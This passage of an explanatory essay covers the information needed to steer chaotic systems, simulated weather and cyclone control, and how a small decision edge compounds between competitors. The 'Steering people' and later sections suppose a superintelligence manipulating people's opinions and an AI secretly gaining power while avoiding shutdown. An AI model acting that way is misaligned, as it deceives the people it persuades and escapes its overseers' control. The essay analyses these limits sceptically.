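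To see why, suppose the controller knows only that *x* lies in a certain range. With two bits, it can learn which quarter of the range contains *x*, but the system then stretches that quarter to five times its width. The uncertainty therefore grows by 25% at every step, whatever push the controller applies. With three bits, it can identify the correct eighth, which stretches to only 5/8 of the old range. Repeating two bits, two bits and three bits is just enough, because three steps multiply the uncertainty by 5<sup>3</sup>, or 125, while the seven bits divide it by 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128. Noise adds a little uncertainty at each step, but the total stays bounded as long as the rest keeps shrinking.

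To predict this system 100 steps ahead, a forecaster would need about 232 bits of information at the start, which means measuring its state to an impossible precision of about one part in 10<sup>70</sup>. Steering the system for 100 steps also takes about 232 bits, but the controller can collect them two or three at a time with a crude instrument.

Controlling a system with many variables takes more information. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), the minimum number of bits a controller needs per step for a linear system is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors in all the directions in which errors grow. If errors grow fivefold in one direction, double in another and shrink in a third, the controller needs 2.3 + 1 = 3.3 bits per step. For nonlinear systems, which include most chaotic ones, keeping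 the system near a chosen point is a fundamentally different problem from controlling it from any starting state.

A cubic metre of turbulent air near the ground has room for about 8 billion of the smallest eddies, and each changes within a fraction of a second. Nobody could measure and push each one, but weakening a storm would not require controlling every eddy in it.

### Simulated control of the weather

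Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested steering on a chaotic system of three equations that Lorenz published in 1963. The system's path loops around two centres, forming a shape like a butterfly's wings, and switches from one wing to the other at irregular times. Miyoshi and Sun wanted to keep the path on one wing.

Their controller received only noisy measurements of the system, once every eight time steps. It ran three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the current state. If any forecast showed the system switching wings, the controller nudged the system at each of the next seven steps, choosing the nudges by comparing a forecast with a switch to one without. With forecasts only four loops long, and nudges less than 4% as large as the typical measurement error, the controller kept the system on one wing in 39 of 40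 trials, each about 107 loops long.

The controller still needed good short forecasts. It usually failed when the forecasts covered less than about 2.5 loops, and random nudges were ineffective. The size of the nudges also mattered. Nudges less than half as large succeeded in only 2 of 40 trials, and nudges ten times as large succeeded in only 21. The controller had the exact equations, which nobody has for the atmosphere. *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) later used small nudges to avoid extreme events in a larger system, even when the controller could observe only part of it.

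*Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to a much more realistic simulation of a tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, the controller used 100 one-hour forecasts to decide where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea. The most effective places were about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. Removing vapour there weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, so they released less heat and the winds slowed. The storm weakened in every test except the one that limited the interventions to the smallest areas.

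Earlier research had suggested that weakening a cyclone by cooling the sea would require treating about 100,000 square kilometres. Sawada and colleagues found that treating less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time could be enough if the target area moved as the storm changed. But their simulation removed about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air from the lowest 500 metres, which is roughly 300,000 tonnes of water over 1,000 square kilometres. Chemical films on the sea can halve evaporation in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work in a real storm, and moving the operation every hour would be difficult. Sawada and colleagues also used the same model for the simulated storm and the forecasts, and they did not measure how often the method would succeed.

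Limited computing power is one obstacle to controlling the weather. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes using small, well-timed nudges to divert dangerous weather, a strategy called "Weather Jiu-Jitsu". It concludes that calculating the best time, place and size for each nudge in a full model of the atmosphere is not practical. A hypercomputer could do this calculation, so it might improve weather control more than long-range forecasts. It would still need frequent measurements and some way to move the air or water.

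Researchers have started using AI weather models because they need much less computing power. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for changes to a model's starting state that would alter its rainfall forecast. But AI models do not reproduce the butterfly effect, so a tiny change that works in one of them might have a quite different effect in the real atmosphere.

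Long-term averages may be easier to steer than individual storms. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (2026), a program planned ocean cooling over a series of short periods and joined the plans. The resulting pattern returned a simulated, warmed climate to its original state and also worked in two other climate models without adjustment.

### Steering people

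A superintelligence might try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. But Heninger estimates that small differences in the activity of neurons usually grow so fast that a simulated brain would stop matching the real one in less than a second. The superintelligence would have to rely on general knowledge of how people behave, as human persuaders do. He thinks there may be a fairly low limit on how persuasive it could be. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and point out how hard it is for an adult to talk a child out of a toy.

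General knowledge may still be enough to persuade people well. An adult who cannot argue a child out of a toy can distract the child or offer something better. Skilled persuaders find out which points someone's opinion depends on and address those. A superintelligence might do this better than any person, but nobody knows how much better. Heninger suggests in his AI Impacts report that the most effective brainwashing people have achieved would give some idea of the limit, but he had not looked into it.

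The story about a tone of voice instead requires a small, unnoticed influence that has large effects later. Suppose a chatbot is trying to change someone's opinion of an economic policy. If it argues openly, it can respond to each objection, as a controller responds to each new measurement. But if it makes one subtle remark and never talks to the person again, it cannot correct anything that goes wrong.

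How much a persuader must predict also depends on whom they need to convince. Shifting the average opinion of a large group does not require knowing which people will change their minds, but a plan that depends on one official requires predicting that official's response correctly.

### How a small edge compounds

An agent competing with rivals needs only to make somewhat better decisions than they do, even if it predicts poorly in absolute terms. A small advantage can grow if each success provides resources for the next decision.

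Suppose an AI and a rival start with equal resources. Each good decision increases a competitor's resources by 1%, and each bad one reduces them by 1%. The AI is right 55% of the time and the rival 52%. After *n* decisions each, the typical ratio of the AI's resources to the rival's is

(1.01/0.99)<sup>0.03*n*</sup>,

where 0.03 is the difference between their success rates.

| Decisions each | Chance that the AI is ahead | Typical ratio of resources |
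|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | About 400 |

Neither competitor has to look beyond the next decision, so speed can partly replace foresight. An AI that made one decision a minute would make 10,000 in a week, while a board of directors that made one a week would need about 190 years. But speed helps only if results arrive equally fast. A trader may learn within a minute whether a decision was good, but a company that builds a factory may have to wait years.

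The advantage also grows this much only if the outcomes are largely independent and the gains are reinvested at the same rate of return. If all 10,000 decisions depend on whether the same war breaks out, they amount to a single decision, and the AI's advantage is only 3 percentage points. If every good decision earned a fixed $1 and every bad one lost $1, the AI would expect to make $1,000 over 10,000 decisions and the rival $400, a ratio of only 2.5. Investors face a similar limit on reinvestment when their own trades move prices.

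Rare disasters can cancel the advantage. If each decision carries a 0.1% risk of losing everything, an agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. An AI that was secretly trying to gain power might face such a risk at every step, because being caught once could lead people to shut it down.

Rivals can also catch up. If Barak and Edelman are right that people will have excellent AI tools, the rival's success rate might rise from 52% to 54.9%. The typical ratio after 10,000 decisions would then be about 1.2 instead of 400.
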